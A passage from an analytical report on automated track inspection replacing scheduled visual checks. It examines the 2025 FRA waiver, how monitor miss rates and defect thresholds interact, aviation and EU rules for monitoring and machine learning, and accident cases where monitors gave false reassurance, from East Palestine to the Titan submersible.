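Opponents of the petition also cite the September 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, which killed three people. Both congressional letters quote the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the derailment, as writing that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

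But human inspection also failed at Joplin. Investigators found that BNSF's inspectors should have flagged the poor track, according to the Associated Press article *Investigators say poor track conditions caused a 2021 Amtrak derailment in Montana*. An inspector's workload probably kept him from examining the site on foot. The Spokesman-Review's *NTSB blames poor track conditions for fatal 2021 Amtrak derailment* reports that he had to cover an average of about 73 miles of track a day.

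The board also thought that geometry equipment on a locomotive could have detected the deteriorating track earlier that day, according to Trains' *NTSB says track conditions caused fatal 2021 Empire Builder derailment*. FreightWaves' *NTSB* notes that the board recommended more inspections of both kinds. That is close to the unions' position, but the accident shows that a scheduled inspection protects trains only if the inspector has time to do it properly.

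### How much inspectors miss

The arithmetic above assumed that an inspector misses 10% of faults. There is little evidence for any particular figure, and *Human factors and the reliability of airframe visual inspection* describes studies of the subject as still rare. In one laboratory experiment, people examining a complex product had an expected miss rate of 15%. A review by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, of how people interpret ultrasonic inspections cites a 1959 finding that experienced radiologists miss 30% of positive cases. Those people had the product or image in front of them. A track inspector often works from a moving vehicle and looks at track that is nearly all sound, so the miss rate may well be higher.

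The waiver records allow a rough estimate of the share of geometry defects that inspectors miss. BNSF's inspectors found 156 geometry defects and its machines found 719. Depending on how far the two lists overlap, the inspectors found between 18% and 22% of the geometry defects on record and missed about four in five. The same calculation for Union Pacific shows that inspectors found between 31% and 46%. These figures may understate the share that inspectors found, because the machines sometimes recorded the same defect more than once and crews may have repaired some defects before an inspector arrived. Even so, the miss rate for geometry was probably far above 10%.

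BNSF's most serious geometry defects, those that require the railroad to lower the track's speed class by two or more steps, show the opposite pattern. BMWED counts at least 42 that inspectors found and only 10 that machines found. Inspectors may have found more partly because they checked the track more often. They came twice a week, so if the machines ran only once a month, the inspectors would often have reached a fast-growing fault first. In that case, BNSF could get the same benefit by running its machines more often. The union also complains that the railroads' submissions are too incomplete to verify, which weakens its own comparisons as well as the railroads' case.

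The visual check matters most for faults in spikes, ties and drains, but we can't make a similar estimate of how many it misses, because these records contain no second list from the geometry machines to compare with the inspectors'.

### The cost of keeping every check

The main argument against keeping every scheduled inspection is that each one costs money, takes up track time and puts workers at risk. These drawbacks are real, but the railroads have not yet shown how many injuries fewer inspections would prevent, and Norfolk Southern's trial saved far less track time than the cut in inspections might suggest.

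Some railroads keep scheduled checks even when they are allowed to cut them. A waiver has let Norfolk Southern reduce inspections around Altoona, Pennsylvania, since August 2026, but the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not done so and was using the machines only to supplement inspections (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). Two trains have derailed there since the waiver took effect, but inspections had not been reduced, so the derailments are not evidence against reducing them.

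The cost argument doesn't answer the points about coverage and independence, because saving money by skipping an inspection doesn't help a railroad find a rotten tie. But cost does show that the unions' principle needs a limit. If a second weekly inspection is worthwhile because it may find what the first one missed, so is a third, or one every day. To show that two is the right number, the unions would need figures on how quickly the faults that only people can see lead to failure, and their statements don't include any.

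Inspectors' time is also limited. In *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (2021), France, Melnik and colleagues studied how inspections can go wrong at three passenger railroads, with and without geometry machines. A main theme was the need to manage pressure on time and resources. Titus's amendment specifies how often inspectors must cover the track but does not limit how many miles they cover in a day. A short-staffed railroad could comply with two hurried drives a week, even if one slow walk would find more faults. Cardwell blames the railroads for the shortage, saying they have cut their workforce by more than 30%. More inspectors would allow inspections to be both frequent and careful, but would cost the railroads more.

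## The case for dropping checks only under set conditions

The middle position lets an operator drop a check as long as it reports its results and brings the check back if those results get worse. The Federal Railroad Administration took this position on 5 December 2025, when it granted part of what the railroads had asked for. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the waiver as a way to expand field testing and collect data, so the regulator is using it partly to find out whether the reduced schedule is safe.

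### The terms of the waiver

The waiver lasts five years, and any railroad can use it, including commuter railroads. A railroad must give 30 days' notice, name the lines it wants to include, hand over the previous month's inspection records and train its inspectors. It can't change the list for a year, so it can't withdraw lines that are doing badly during that time.

Inspectors may then examine those lines by eye once a week instead of twice, as long as a machine measures all main tracks and sidings at least once a month. A qualified employee reviews the machine's data, and any reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the review shows it to be an error. Someone must also measure each defect on site. The railroad reports its results in the first five days of the next month, and the regulator publishes the reports with its own analysis.

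The railroads had asked for looser terms:

| | Railroads' petition | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual inspections | twice a month | once a week |
| Machine runs | once a month | once a month |
| Normal inspections return | after two months over a limit | the next inspection week |
| Time allowed to deal with a severe defect | 48 hours | none |

Under the waiver, geometry defects must not exceed 2.0 per 100 miles tested. For severe defects, which require the railroad to lower the track's speed class by two or more steps, the limit is 0.1 per 100 miles. The railroad must calculate both rates by the Saturday after a machine run. If either exceeds its limit, twice-weekly inspection resumes the next day and continues until the rate is back within the limit. The regulator rejected a two-month grace period because it would have left too much risk of derailment.

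The regulator chose weekly inspection because that was the most common frequency in the earlier trials, and it wants to see the first year's results before considering a further cut. The Long Island Rail Road is an older precedent. It inspects by eye once a week and runs a staffed geometry car every quarter, under a waiver that dates from the 1970s. But the regulator handles commuter lines separately because their equipment and operations are so different, and it drew no conclusion from Long Island's record in its decision.

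### A limit on the defects that the machine finds

Both limits count only the defects that the machine finds, so a machine that starts missing defects makes the track look better. Suppose a line has 4 geometry defects per 100 miles and the machine misses 10% of them. It reports 3.6, which is over the limit, so the second weekly inspection resumes. If a dirty lens then raises the miss rate to 60%, the machine reports 1.6, and the railroad gets its waiver back even though the track is no better.

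If a line has *D* geometry defects per 100 miles and the machine misses a fraction *m* of them, the railroad keeps the waiver as long as *D*(1 − *m*) is no more than 2.0. At a miss rate of 10%, the track can have about 2.2 defects per 100 miles before inspectors return. At 50% it can have 4, and at 90% it can have 20.

The remedy is also an odd match for the problem. Too many geometry defects bring back an extra visual inspection, although the railroads' own records suggest that inspectors miss most of them. Rotten ties and blocked drains, which inspectors are better at finding, don't count towards either limit. The rule makes more sense as an incentive. The regulator regards a high defect rate as a sign that a railroad isn't maintaining its track properly, and the threat of losing the waiver gives the railroad a reason to maintain it.

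A railroad could also bring the rate down without repairing anything. The geometry limits are looser on slower track, so a temporary speed restriction can turn a defect into an acceptable reading. The regulator encourages railroads to slow trains over doubtful track until they have repaired it, but forbids them from imposing a blanket restriction just before a machine run and lifting it afterwards without making the repairs.

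### Large and small reporting groups

The limits apply to the average for a group of lines, and the railroad proposes the groups. Union Pacific divided its 2,198 miles of track into ten groups. CSX put 4,516 miles, in 40 subdivisions, into one group, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026).

This choice greatly affects how strict the waiver is. One severe defect puts a group over the limit of 0.1 unless the machine has tested at least 1,000 miles. An average Union Pacific group has about 220 miles of track, so one severe defect in one monthly run would bring back the second inspection. One run over all of CSX's group could find four severe defects without going over the limit.

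A large group's average can also hide one bad line. In April 2026, before its waiver began, CSX's machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or about 0.22 per 100 miles. If 39 of the 40 subdivisions stayed at that rate and the machines tested all 40 equally, the last one could have about 71 defects per 100 miles before the group's average passed 2.0. But a railroad with one group also risks more inspections, because going over a limit brings back the second inspection on every line.

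The rate also depends on how often the machine runs. If all of CSX's April testing was on the lines in its waiver, the machines covered them about six times. A machine that returns soon after a repair adds miles to the total but finds few new defects. Measured against miles of track instead of miles tested, the same 60 defects come to 1.3 per 100 miles. Frequent runs find defects sooner, so CSX deserves some credit for the lower figure, but that figure isn't comparable with the rate at a railroad that runs its machines once a month.

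### Terms that could reveal a miss

Several other terms of the waiver can expose defects that the machine missed. The most useful is the requirement to report every defect with its type, location and whether a machine or an inspector found it. If an inspector finds a geometry defect two days after a machine passed the same spot without an exception, the machine probably missed it. If the inspector finds it three weeks later, the defect may have developed since the run. A rotten tie found by an inspector can't help estimate the machine's miss rate for geometry defects, but it does show that track can have other kinds of defect after a run with no exceptions.

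BMWED reports many cases in which inspectors found defects after a machine had passed over the same track. The union's summary can't be used to estimate a miss rate because it doesn't separate out the geometry defects or give the number of days since the machine's last run.

Even with that work done, visual inspection is a weak test of the machines. By BMWED's account, CSX's inspectors covered 56,989 miles in April and found 252 defects, none of them geometry defects. The union also lists one severe defect among the inspectors' finds, which is hard to reconcile with that zero because the regulator defines a severe defect as a kind of geometry defect. If the zero is right, the inspectors caught none of the geometry defects the machines missed, however many there were. The same figures support the union on coverage, because the machines' 60 finds were all geometry defects and so included none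 of the other faults the inspectors found.

Site visits could even lead a railroad to miss real defects. Railroad officials told the union that inspectors sent to verify CSX's machine-found defects could not find 33% of them. Some of those were presumably false alarms. But the machine measures track under the weight of a train, and an inspector with hand tools may not be able to see a defect that appears only under load. A railroad that treated every such case as a false alarm would dismiss some real defects. The waiver's wording gives some protection, because it allows a reviewer to use the machine's data to reject an exception but doesn't mention rejecting one because an inspector found nothing.

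Railroads must also tell the regulator within 24 hours about any derailment on waiver track, however minor the damage, and later report the cause if the track was to blame. That is much faster than the public accident data, which appear after three months according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Data Release Schedule* (2023). But derailments are too rare to show how often the machine misses defects. Crews will find most missed defects before a train derails, and a month without a derailment is likely even if the machine is working badly.

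The regulator's own measuring cars offer the best check on geometry because they can run over the same track and find defects that the railroad's machine did not report. However, they have much the same blind spots as the machines they check. Under the waiver, the regulator may use these cars, but there is no minimum, and no one has to re-measure a random sample of the track that the machine passed as clean. The regulator can suspend a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for instance after derailments caused by track or if reports from the regulator's inspectors differ significantly from the railroad's.

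Two less conspicuous terms cover gaps in the inspection data. Each machine run must include a record of whether the equipment was working, and each monthly report must list the stretches of track that missed an inspection. Without this information, a mile the machine never measured would look the same as a mile with no defects.

BMWED also wants the railroads to publish the underlying measurements. Union Pacific and BNSF submitted logs of machine movements and lists of exceptions, which the union says falls short of what the waiver requires. The regulator's term, "inspection records", could mean either the measurements or the logs and lists. The union has a good point about missed defects, though, because a list of exceptions contains only the machine's warnings. Someone with the full measurements could look up a defect that an inspector found and see whether the machine had recorded a reading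 just inside the limit or nothing unusual.

### The first months

Union Pacific began inspecting less often on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines on 5 April. CSX announced in June that it would start on 1 July, and BNSF planned to add its northern lines on 5 July. BMWED expected nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track miles to come under the waiver in July. Norfolk Southern joined in August.

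BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the union's reading of the first monthly reports, counts about 3,573 defects found by inspectors and 454 found by machines. The union's web page gives figures for the same first month that add up to about 3,170 and 247. The two sets may cover different lines or periods, but they differ enough that neither deserves much weight. Inspectors also look for far more kinds of defect than the machines do, so these totals can't show which is better at finding the defects that both can detect.

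The reports are more informative about whether the safeguards work. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for severe defects in the first month, so under the waiver's terms, twice-weekly inspection should have resumed on those routes the following week. In its letter, BMWED treats the three routes as a warning sign, and it may be right, but in groups this small, one severe defect on each route could have been enough to exceed the limit. The three routes also show that the trigger can work when groups are small.

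BNSF reported that its machines had left more than 1,000 miles untested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100, or about 5% of its waiver track. Jefferies (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told senators on behalf of the Association of American Railroads that BNSF was inspecting track weekly or more often. Both could be true, since a railroad can run its machines often on busy lines and still miss others. BMWED says the regulator had to monitor both railroads to make sure they did not inspect less often where the machines had not run.

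Union Pacific reported three derailments on its waiver track in just over a month, and BNSF's first report included no derailment data. The union doesn't give the causes or say how many derailments those lines usually have, so we can't tell whether fewer inspections made any difference. Jefferies made the opposite case by citing 2025, when the industry's rate of accidents caused by track was the lowest ever. But no railroad used the new waiver until March 2026, so the 2025 rate can't show its effect.

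Altoona, Pennsylvania, has drawn the most public attention. Five cars derailed on Norfolk Southern's main line there on 1 December 2026, the fifth derailment in the county this year and the 20th since 2014, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the railroad has not yet given a cause. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it was still inspecting the region's track on the ordinary schedule as of the end of October.

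There is therefore no reason to blame the waiver, but the derailments do raise a question about that schedule. The Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026) reports that after the fourth derailment, the local congressman, John Joyce, asked Norfolk Southern why routine inspections had not identified the risk. The answer depends on what caused the derailments, since an inspector can't prevent one that starts with a broken wheel.

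Altoona can't supply evidence for the waiver either. The regulator has ruled that if a railroad doesn't reduce its visual inspections, its data can't show that reducing them is safe. This closes the loophole that weakened several earlier trials, but it also means that a railroad that keeps its inspections out of caution can't help answer the question the waiver is meant to answer.

A year has passed since the decision, but no railroad has yet spent a full year under the waiver. *Automated track inspection goes national*, by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the waiver, suggests that good results could support permanent changes to the inspection rules. Before making such changes, the regulator would need evidence of a low defect rate, and would also need to know how many defects the machines missed and how much longer the faults that only inspectors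 can see stayed in the track.

### Maintenance credit in aviation

Aviation regulators call this kind of permission a *maintenance credit*. It allows an operator to drop, delay or change a scheduled task because monitoring covers it. In helicopters, this monitoring is usually done by a health and usage monitoring system, which measures vibration in the gearboxes, shafts and rotors. Most of these systems compare features of the vibration with thresholds, and some add anomaly detectors.

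The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out how to earn a credit in Advisory Circular 29-2C, its guidance on large helicopters. Besides installing the equipment safely, the applicant has to name the maintenance task it wants to change and work out what would happen if the system gave a wrong answer about the part involved. The FAA expects stronger evidence when the consequence would be worse. Direct evidence can come from defects found in service or from tests in which engineers deliberately fit a damaged part. The system then goes through a controlled introduction to service, in which the operator checks that it performs as the applicant predicted before relying on it fully. Another circular, 43-218, covers operators that want to use aircraft health monitoring in their maintenance programmes.

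The main difference between this and the railroad waiver is that the waiver's permission matches its evidence less closely. Suppose a mechanic removes a cover every 50 flight hours to look at a bearing, and can also see a bracket behind it that sometimes corrodes. Good evidence that vibration monitoring finds bearing damage would support a credit for the bearing, but not leaving the cover closed, because the vibration sensor can't detect corrosion on the bracket. The railroads' evidence concerns track geometry, but the waiver halves an inspection that also covers ties, drains and switches.

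A railroad could reply that an inspector still comes every week, whereas a full credit may remove a task altogether. This is a fair defence of a small reduction, but it gets weaker with each further cut unless the railroads produce evidence about the other faults.

The aviation method is difficult to apply because serious gearbox defects are rare. An applicant may have only a few real cases to show, and a part deliberately damaged on a test rig may not behave like one that wears out in flight. Strict evidence rules can therefore delay any credit for a useful monitor for years. Operators can still use the monitor to find faults early in the meantime, which is the arrangement the track workers' union wants for railroads.

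### European rules on machine learning

A machine-learning model raises a further problem, because its miss rate can change in conditions that were not in its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and its examples include two maintenance uses. One system finds damage in inspection images, and the other uses an aircraft's history to determine when the aircraft needs a corrosion inspection, so it can advise delaying one.

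EASA asks the developer to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which it calls the operational design domain, and to show that the training and test data represent them. In service, the system should detect inputs that fall outside those conditions. Suppose a developer trains a corrosion model on aircraft based inland, and an airline then moves an inland aircraft to a coastal airport. The model might keep advising that the inspection can wait, because its training data included no aircraft exposed to salt air. Under EASA's approach, the system should alert the user that the aircraft is outside its domain. EASA also asks for explanations that suit the user and for recorded data, so that the operator can keep checking the system's safety after approval.

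None of this sets a maximum miss rate, and the concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has binding requirements, but its high-risk category for "critical infrastructure" is narrower than the name suggests. It covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that monitors a gas network for dangerous pressure could qualify, but one that only schedules pump repairs to save money probably would not, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

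Railways and aircraft are not on that list. The Act largely leaves them to their own safety laws, and its requirements for high-risk systems apply to them only when the EU writes those requirements into the rules for each sector. The Act does not cover most simple alarms, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. A track geometry machine that compares measurements with fixed limits would probably be exempt on both grounds.

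For a system that qualifies, the provider must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, state its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign competent people to that oversight and monitor the system in use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a miss rate. If failures are rare enough, a provider could therefore state 99.8% accuracy for a monitor that misses most of them. However, the duty to manage risk should lead the provider to look at the misses separately.

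As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products under other listed safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Operators should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

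## Cases in which monitored equipment was passed as sound and then failed

Operators who want to drop a check collect evidence of what their monitor finds, but evidence of what monitors miss comes mostly from accident investigations and recalls. In the cases below, people kept using equipment that needed action, either because a monitor gave an all-clear or because they misjudged its warning. None is known to have depended on a modern machine-learning model. The railway detectors and the submersible's alarm used limits that people had set. The helicopter's system combined vibration trends with magnets that catch metal particles. The recall documents for the cars don't explain how the battery software reaches its decisions. Cases chosen because something failed can't give a miss rate, but they show at which step the reassurance went wrong.

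### A railway bearing that overheated between detectors

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. An evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days.

Hot bearing detectors stand beside the track and use infrared sensors to measure each bearing as a train passes. What matters is how much hotter the bearing is than the outside air. A sound bearing usually runs 20 to 25°F above it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) gives the last 11 readings for the bearing that failed:

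| Time | Detector | °F above outside air | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:45 to 7:13 pm | eight detectors, LaCarne to Rootstown | 44, 41, 40, 43, 25, 21, 27, 43 | none |
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38 | none |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103 | spike alert, to the monitoring desk only |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253 | alarm to the crew and the desk |

Norfolk Southern's system sent a radio alarm to the crew only if a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the surrounding air. It sent lesser alerts to a monitoring desk if a bearing was more than 170°F hotter than the air, was 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of its axle, or showed a rising trend or sudden spike in temperature between detectors.

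The bearing's temperature at Salem was 67 degrees below the lower fixed limit. The temperature difference between the two ends of the axle was probably also well below its limit, since it would have been about 80 degrees if the other bearing was sound. Only the spike rule triggered an alert. One analyst was on duty, working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the whole network. Three other trains had critical alarms at the time, and the analyst didn't notice the spike alert.

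Noticing the alert might not have stopped the train. The procedure required the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but it set no time limit and didn't require an inspection. A different alert, for a bearing that had trended hot over several detectors, did require one. The crew heard nothing after Salem and drove on, so the silence had the same effect on them as an all-clear.

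A security camera near the Salem detector filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed. The detector measured the bearing at only 103°F above air temperature, and later tests found that the detector was working as designed. A limit of 170°F therefore looks much too high.

The spacing of the detectors mattered as much as the limit. The bearing failed about 40 minutes after the Salem reading, and the train took 39 minutes to reach the next detector. If the Salem reading marks the start of the P-F interval, the train spent nearly all of that interval between detectors. The crew received the radio alarm about a minute before the derailment, when the engineer was already slowing for a red signal.

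If the railroad had placed another detector halfway between those two, and the bearing had heated steadily, the new detector would have read about 178°F above the air temperature. By the Federal Railroad Administration's account, that alert would have gone to the same busy analyst and not to the crew, because the reading would have been below 200°F.

After the accident, the six biggest railroads promised to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop a train for any bearing more than 170°F above air temperature. According to Fortune (2024), neither measure would likely have prevented this derailment. The last three detectors were already 15 miles apart on average, with gaps of 10 and 20 miles, and Norfolk Southern already used a 170°F threshold. Because an average allows long gaps, a maximum distance between detectors, together with a firm rule to stop at 170°F, would have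 given the crew a better chance.

### Battery software that missed bad cells

In 2024 Chrysler recalled some plug-in hybrid Jeeps because their batteries could catch fire. The fault was damage to the separator, the thin layer that keeps the two electrodes of a battery cell apart. The remedy included software meant to detect bad cells, so that dealers could replace the batteries that needed it.

By 13 October 2025, nine vehicles that had received the software had caught fire. Chrysler decided that the software was ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities, according to the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025). Another ten fires started in vehicles whose cells were not covered by the first recall. Their owners had been falsely reassured by a decision about which cells were suspect, rather than by the software.

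Chrysler then recalled 320,065 vehicles, including those it had already treated. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* told owners to park outside, away from buildings and other vehicles, and not to charge the battery until a dealer had applied the new remedy. The company knew of one injury possibly related to the fault.

Under that advice, the owner can go back to charging the car in a garage overnight once a dealer has installed the remedy software. From then on, the owner's only sign that the battery is safe is that the software has given no warning. The filing lists no other warning that an owner might notice before a fire.

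Chrysler hasn't said which abnormalities the software missed. If the damage left no trace in the measurements the software uses, a different kind of measurement would be needed. If it left a trace too faint to pass the limit, a lower limit might be enough. The company and its battery supplier were still investigating the cause, which they thought involved separator damage combined with "other complex interactions" in the cell.

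The number of fires is also a poor measure of how many defective batteries the software missed. Chrysler estimates that 5% of the recalled vehicles, or about 16,000, have the defect, and it knew of 19 fires. A defective battery that the software passes may not catch fire for years, or at all.

The new remedy is again software, followed by a new battery if needed. Chrysler is also extending the warranty, with no limit on time or mileage, for customers whose cars display a message about the defect. The extension doesn't help owners whose cars should display the message but fail to. The filing includes no test results showing that the new software detects what the old version missed.

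In a 2021 recall, General Motors supplied diagnostic software to find defective battery modules in its electric Chevrolet Bolt. In July 2024, its bulletin *High Voltage Battery Fire Detection* told dealers that the software might not have been correctly installed in some cars from the 2020 to 2022 model years. Such a car might fail to identify a defective module, and its driver would see no warning. The company found the installation problem through its service records, and the bulletin mentions no fires in these cars.

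The Bolt software also acts on its own finding that the battery is sound. It first limits the battery to 80% of full charge, then removes the limit without a visit to the dealer if it detects no anomaly in about 6,200 miles. This is more cautious than allowing a full charge from the start. But if the software can't detect a particular fault, 6,200 miles without a detected anomaly are no evidence that the fault is absent, and the car will start charging a battery with that fault to 100%.

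### A metal particle in a helicopter gearbox

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL crashed into the North Sea after its main gearbox broke up and it lost its main rotor. The crash killed both pilots and all 14 passengers (Werfelman, 2012).

The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system tracked vibration and also had magnetic plugs, called chip detectors, that caught metal particles from the gearbox. According to an early report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2009), the operator usually transferred the data to a ground computer each day, where software tracked trends for individual components.

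On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the crash, maintenance staff found a particle on the chip detector for the epicyclic module, the part of the gearbox where planet gears turn around a central gear. The operator planned to replace the whole gearbox, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, but the gearbox stayed in the helicopter. AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) lists the staff's actions after this discovery as a contributory factor, because those actions left them unaware that the particle came from a failing planet gear.

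The monitoring then detected no further sign of the fault. The AAIB thought one reason was a ring of magnets inside the gearbox, which made the chip detector less likely to catch debris from the epicyclic module. The magnets presumably held particles that would otherwise have reached the detector. The gear may also have shed less metal than expected. Chip detectors are suited to detecting spalling, in which flakes break away from a worn bearing surface, but the AAIB (2011) notes in its summary that the start of this failure didn't entirely fit that pattern.

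After an engineer finds a particle, 36 hours without another are reassuring only if the monitor would probably have detected a failing gear in that time. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a failing gear at 20%, and a sound gearbox would produce no more particles. If the monitor would detect a failing gear 90% of the time over those hours, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would detect one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 17%. An engineer who assumed a 90% detection rate when the true rate was 20% would keep flying a dangerous gearbox.

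FlightGlobal reports that the monitoring system had recorded chip indications from the epicyclic module that could have warned of gear wear, but that these were missed on the ground. The AAIB's summary calls the particle the only indication of the coming failure, so the recorded indications may have come from the same debris.

Within weeks of the accident, the AAIB (2009) recommended that the manufacturer, Eurocopter, urgently develop an inspection of the epicyclic module's internal parts. It later asked for a review of the planet gears' design, operating life and inspection, according to the AAIB's record of its recommendations. In April 2016, a second-stage planet gear, the same type of part, still failed in a related model in Norway, killing all 13 people on board (FAA, *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*).

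### A submersible that relied on its monitor

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its owner, OceanGate, built the hull from carbon fibre, whereas submersibles for such depths usually have steel or titanium hulls. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of 3,363 metres and killed all five people on board. Official reports on the accident include *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, and *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026), from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

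OceanGate used monitoring in place of tests and inspections that would normally come first. When a contractor asked about modelling how repeated dives would weaken the hull, the company answered that its acoustic system would detect damage in real time. OceanGate never tested a hull of the final design to failure. Staff told the NTSB that ultrasonic inspection was impractical or impossible. A coating and an outer shell hid the hull's surface.

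Eight acoustic sensors picked up the sound of carbon fibres breaking. Software counted every sound above a set loudness as a "hit", starting from zero on each dive, and showed the pilot a green, yellow or red light. A former director of engineering told the NTSB that the light turned yellow at 30 hits and red at 50, though the Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not establish the exact levels. Separately, 16 strain gauges measured how far the hull deformed under pressure, for staff to analyse afterwards.

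On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was coming up from its 80th dive, people on board and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some strain readings. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. After looking at the data, the chief executive told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more deep dives that month, two of them to the Titanic.

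OceanGate had plotted strain and depth against time, which makes dives hard to compare because the submersible doesn't reach a given depth at the same moment each time. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, a standard method. Through dive 80, the points formed a straight line. On the next three dives, the line was no longer straight at depths of less than about 500 metres.

The NTSB's explanation is that layers of the hull had separated. Near the surface, the separated layers deform independently, but deeper down the water presses them together and they behave much like an undamaged hull. The sign of damage was therefore clearest where the pressure was lowest, though most people would look for it elsewhere.

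In the Canadian figures for August 2021, strain at one gauge rose 21% faster with depth between 10 and 300 metres than over the whole dive. On 19 July 2022, four days after the bang, it rose 98% faster. Yet the slopes for the two complete dives were nearly identical. The first 300 metres are less than a tenth of a dive to the Titanic, so an analyst who compared only complete dives would have passed the hull as unchanged.

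The two boards differ on what the bang was. The NTSB concludes that the hull's layers probably separated at the end of dive 80 and that OceanGate should have retired the hull at once. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says that nobody can tell whether the bang led to the change in the readings, because OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly afterwards. Either way, the company had good reason to stop diving until it knew what had happened.

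The NTSB found that the acoustic signals after dive 80 never reached the level needed to trigger the warning lights. OceanGate had set its alert levels using tests of an earlier hull and scale models, all made by different methods from the final hull, so it had no data on how the final hull would sound as it failed. A machine-learning model trained on the same tests would also have lacked that data.

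The monitoring system was silent partly because some of its sensors weren't working. According to the Canadian board, seven of the 16 strain gauges were not working properly before the last dive. The NTSB reported that three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives it reviewed. OceanGate couldn't tell during a dive whether an acoustic sensor was working, because a broken one showed no data.

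The system also ran only during dives, so it recorded nothing while the Titan was on land or under tow. The Titan spent much of the following winter outdoors in St. John's, Newfoundland, and in 2023 a ship towed it through the open ocean. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered more damage between dive 82 and the last dive, and lists freezing and towing among the possible causes. The Canadian board thinks towing alone was unlikely to have damaged a sound hull but might have made existing damage worse.

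Even a correct red light might have come too late. Surfacing from the Titanic wreck and getting everyone out could take more than three and a half hours, and OceanGate didn't know how long before a failure the light would come on.

The company had some grounds for confidence. In 2020 it stopped a test of a scale model because the monitoring data showed that the model was about to fail. Strain readings in its tests usually departed from a straight line before a failure, though the warning time varied. But OceanGate also had evidence that inspection could find serious damage. In 2019 an employee found a crack in the Titan's first hull, and the company scrapped the hull after further tests. Nobody made a comparable inspection of the second hull after the bang.

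The boards' recommendations deal mainly with outside oversight. The NTSB wants the US Coast Guard to have experts study these vessels and then write rules for them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada wants Canada to make international guidelines for passenger submersibles compulsory for every submersible that carries people in Canadian waters or works with a Canadian support ship. An outside inspector could have insisted on an inspection even though OceanGate had reasons of time and money to avoid one.

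### When the reassurance came from engineers

False reassurance can also occur without monitoring equipment. On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed just after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and the pylon holding it tore away from the wing. The crash killed the three crew and more than ten people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board found fatigue cracks in the mount attaching the rear of the pylon to the wing, and a broken bearing race (a metal ring) inside the mount.

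In January 2026 the investigators reported that Boeing, which is responsible for the MD-11, had written to airlines in 2011 about four earlier failures of this ring on three aircraft. Boeing advised them to look at the part during a regular visual inspection, but also said that a failure would not endanger the flight.

In this case, people had found the fault on other aircraft and described it correctly. If the broken ring contributed to the cracks in the mount, the mistake was in judging the consequences of the break. An airline that read the letter had little reason to inspect more often or replace the part early. A sensor that detected every broken ring would not have corrected that judgment, and a maintenance assistant that drew on the letter would probably have repeated it.

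### Sorting the causes

Most of these cases had more than one cause, so they appear in several rows of this table. The last column gives the measure most likely to have helped.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault outside what the monitor can detect | G-REDL after 25 March; Titan while stored or towed; possibly the Jeeps | a different method of inspection |
| Threshold set too high | East Palestine; Titan's warning lights; possibly the Jeeps | a lower limit, tested on the same kind of equipment |
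| Data misread | G-REDL's particle; Titan's strain readings | a set method of analysis and a second reader |
| Monitor not working | the Bolts; several of Titan's sensors | a test signal that shows the monitor is working |
| Consequence misjudged | East Palestine's spike alert; the MD-11's bearing; Titan's bang | a rule that requires action until someone has found the cause |

At East Palestine, on G-REDL and on the Titan, the monitoring equipment had registered something wrong before the failure. The Salem spike alert would count as a hit if only the railway detectors were scored, but it was a miss for the train crew, who received no warning. A miss rate measured at the sensor can therefore be much lower than the rate for the whole chain, which also includes the desk that handles alerts, the procedures and the person who decides whether to stop.

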